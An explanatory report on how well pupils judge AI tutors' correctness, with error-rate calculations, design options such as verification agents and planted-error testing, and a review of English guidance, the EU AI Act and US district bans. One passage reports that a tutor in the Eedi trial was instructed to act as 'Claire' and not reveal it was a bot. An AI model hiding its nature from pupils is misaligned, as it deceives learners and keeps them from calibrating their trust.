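A teacher's mistake reaches the whole class too, but No More Marking points out that a few puzzled pupils will often raise their hands. If all 30 pupils judged as the novice does, about nine would see a flaw in a wrong explanation, while only one or two would see a flaw in a correct one, so the teacher would have good reason to check. A pupil alone with a chatbot can rely only on their own impression.

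Rare errors may be harder to notice because pupils get little practice at finding them. At the Eedi trial's error rate of 0.14%, No More Marking estimates that a novice with five lessons a week would meet about 12 errors in a school year, spot about four of them, and wrongly suspect errors in about 437 correct messages. After so many false alarms, a pupil could reasonably start to ignore their own doubts. This is only a calculation, though, and none of the experiments with learners varied the error rate while keeping the tutor mostly accurate.

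The idea that habits formed with a reliable tutor carry over to less reliable tools has even less direct support. To test it, researchers would have to give pupils an accurate tutor for some weeks and then plant errors in a different one. The nearest evidence is Flanagan and colleagues' guessing game, in which many adults kept following a partner that was right at first and then went wrong. The tools do differ in reliability. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), open-source models acting as mathematics tutors were considerably less factual than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was also the judge. A pupil who has learned at school that the tutor is always right may assume the same of a free chatbot at home.

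### Choices for designers and schools

The best-supported choice is to check a tutor's answers before learners see them, because this protects even pupils who can't judge the answers themselves. Khan Academy uses a separate "math agent" to verify calculations before Khanmigo replies. The organisation monitors error rates and says accuracy held steady when it made the agent faster, but it gives no figures, so schools can't compare Khanmigo's accuracy with that of other tutors.

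GPT-4's explanations in the statistics exam contained errors even though it had the correct solutions, so a check has to cover the explanation as well as the final answer. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a system tell the student when it can't confirm an answer. Unlike a disclaimer on every answer, this message would appear only on the unconfirmed ones.

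Schools could also introduce the tutor after pupils have learned the basics of a topic, as Li suggests in Stevens News. The support for this is indirect, because nobody has compared introducing a tutor early with introducing it late. Li's participants who knew less statistics lost more marks when the chatbot made errors, and Helal's pupils judged a robot's answers well when they could solve the questions themselves. However, a few introductory lessons may not be enough. The children in the Scratch study had already had six hour-long lessons on Scratch, and over a third of them still trusted every answer.

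When a tutor does explain, it should show steps that the pupil knows how to check. For factual claims, links to sources are the addition with the best evidence, although that evidence comes from adults, most of whom never clicked the links. Younger pupils would probably need a short passage from a source they can read, shown next to the claim. This is an inference from the adult results, and no trial with children has tested it.

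Keeping a teacher involved is difficult. In the Eedi trial, teachers approved every message and made most of their changes for reasons other than errors, often to cut short a line of questioning that was frustrating a pupil. A classroom teacher can't read 1,500 messages in a lesson to find one or two errors. A teacher who tried might start approving messages without reading them closely, since nearly all would be right.

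Software could instead collect pupils' doubts and show the teacher which explanations draw the most. Suppose 30 pupils receive the same explanation, and each can press a button if it looks wrong. If nine press it, and each judges independently with the novice's accuracy, the explanation is about 94% likely to be wrong, even from a tutor that makes one error in a thousand messages. Classmates often share misconceptions, so the real evidence would be weaker. Many pupils also wouldn't press the button. Li's learners reported only about 15% of errors, even when they could earn a bonus. But several reports about the same explanation would still be much stronger evidence than one pupil's doubt, and they would be most useful for catching the shared flaws that do the most damage.

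Before release, developers should test the tutor with learners of the intended age and plant errors in some of its messages, because an accurate tutor makes too few errors of its own. A developer needs roughly 100 wrong messages to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that pupils accept. If the tutor makes one error per thousand messages, collecting that many would take 100,000 messages, or about 67 class lessons. A few dozen pupils could judge 100 planted errors and a similar number of right messages in an afternoon. Half of the messages should come without explanations, for comparison. Researchers would then have to correct every error with the pupils, as Helal and colleagues did.

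Developers also need to measure the tutor's error rate in real lessons. The Scratch tutor gave incorrect instructions in 7.3% of its responses when the researchers tested it beforehand, but in 19.7% of its responses in the classroom.

Tests of this kind would fill a gap in research as well as in product development. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring for seven elements. These included the tutor's teaching strategy and its results for learners, but not how well learners judged the tutor's advice.

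### Rules and guidance

England's Department for Education updated its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, in January 2026. They apply mainly to companies that supply schools and colleges and address the risk that pupils let a tutor think for them. Under the standards, a product should give hints before solutions and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also record when pupils ask it to do the work and report this to teachers.

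These measures could reduce copying, but they don't address whether pupils can tell good advice from bad. A hint can be wrong too, and it may give the pupil less to check than a full solution would. The record of pupils' requests is similarly limited, because copying a right answer looks the same in it as copying a wrong one.

The standards also expect suppliers to test new versions with realistic users and to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". But the sections on testing and cognitive development don't require evidence that pupils accept a tutor's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A supplier would need to show that its explanations help pupils spot mistakes only if it claimed that they did. According to Parallel Parliament's *Young People* (2026), the education minister Georgia Gould said in March 2026 that the government would also set up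 education benchmarks for AI, which may give it another chance to address this gap.

The standards do address one cause of misplaced trust, by telling developers to avoid names, characters and phrases such as "I think" that make a product seem like a person, except in limited cases such as role-play. In the Eedi trial, which took place before this update, LearnLM's instructions were to act as a tutor called Claire and not let pupils know it was a bot. Pupils knew their tutors might use AI but not which messages it had drafted, so they couldn't have adjusted their trust for those messages.

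The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education suits a person or watch for cheating in tests. A tutor that marks pupils' work and uses the results to steer their learning could therefore fall under the rules, while a chatbot that only answers questions might not.

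The Act requires developers to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems, which would give schools a figure that many products now lack. It also requires that these systems be designed so the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. This is the closest either set of rules comes to addressing calibrated reliance, but it concerns overseers such as teachers, not the pupils who receive the advice. It also doesn't require developers to measure how often anyone accepts wrong answers.

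Some school authorities have decided to keep pupils from using the tools at all. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on pupils' use of generative AI through middle school for the 2026–27 school year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two thirds of the total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Both districts had banned ChatGPT soon after its release and begun to soften their position within a year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible.

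A ban protects pupils from a tutor's errors during lessons, but it treats a tutor that is wrong once in 700 messages the same as one that is wrong once in six. It also can't stop pupils from using a chatbot at home, where no teacher sees the answers. New York's age limit is only loosely related to what children can check, because studies of children suggest that this depends more on their knowledge of the topic than on their age.
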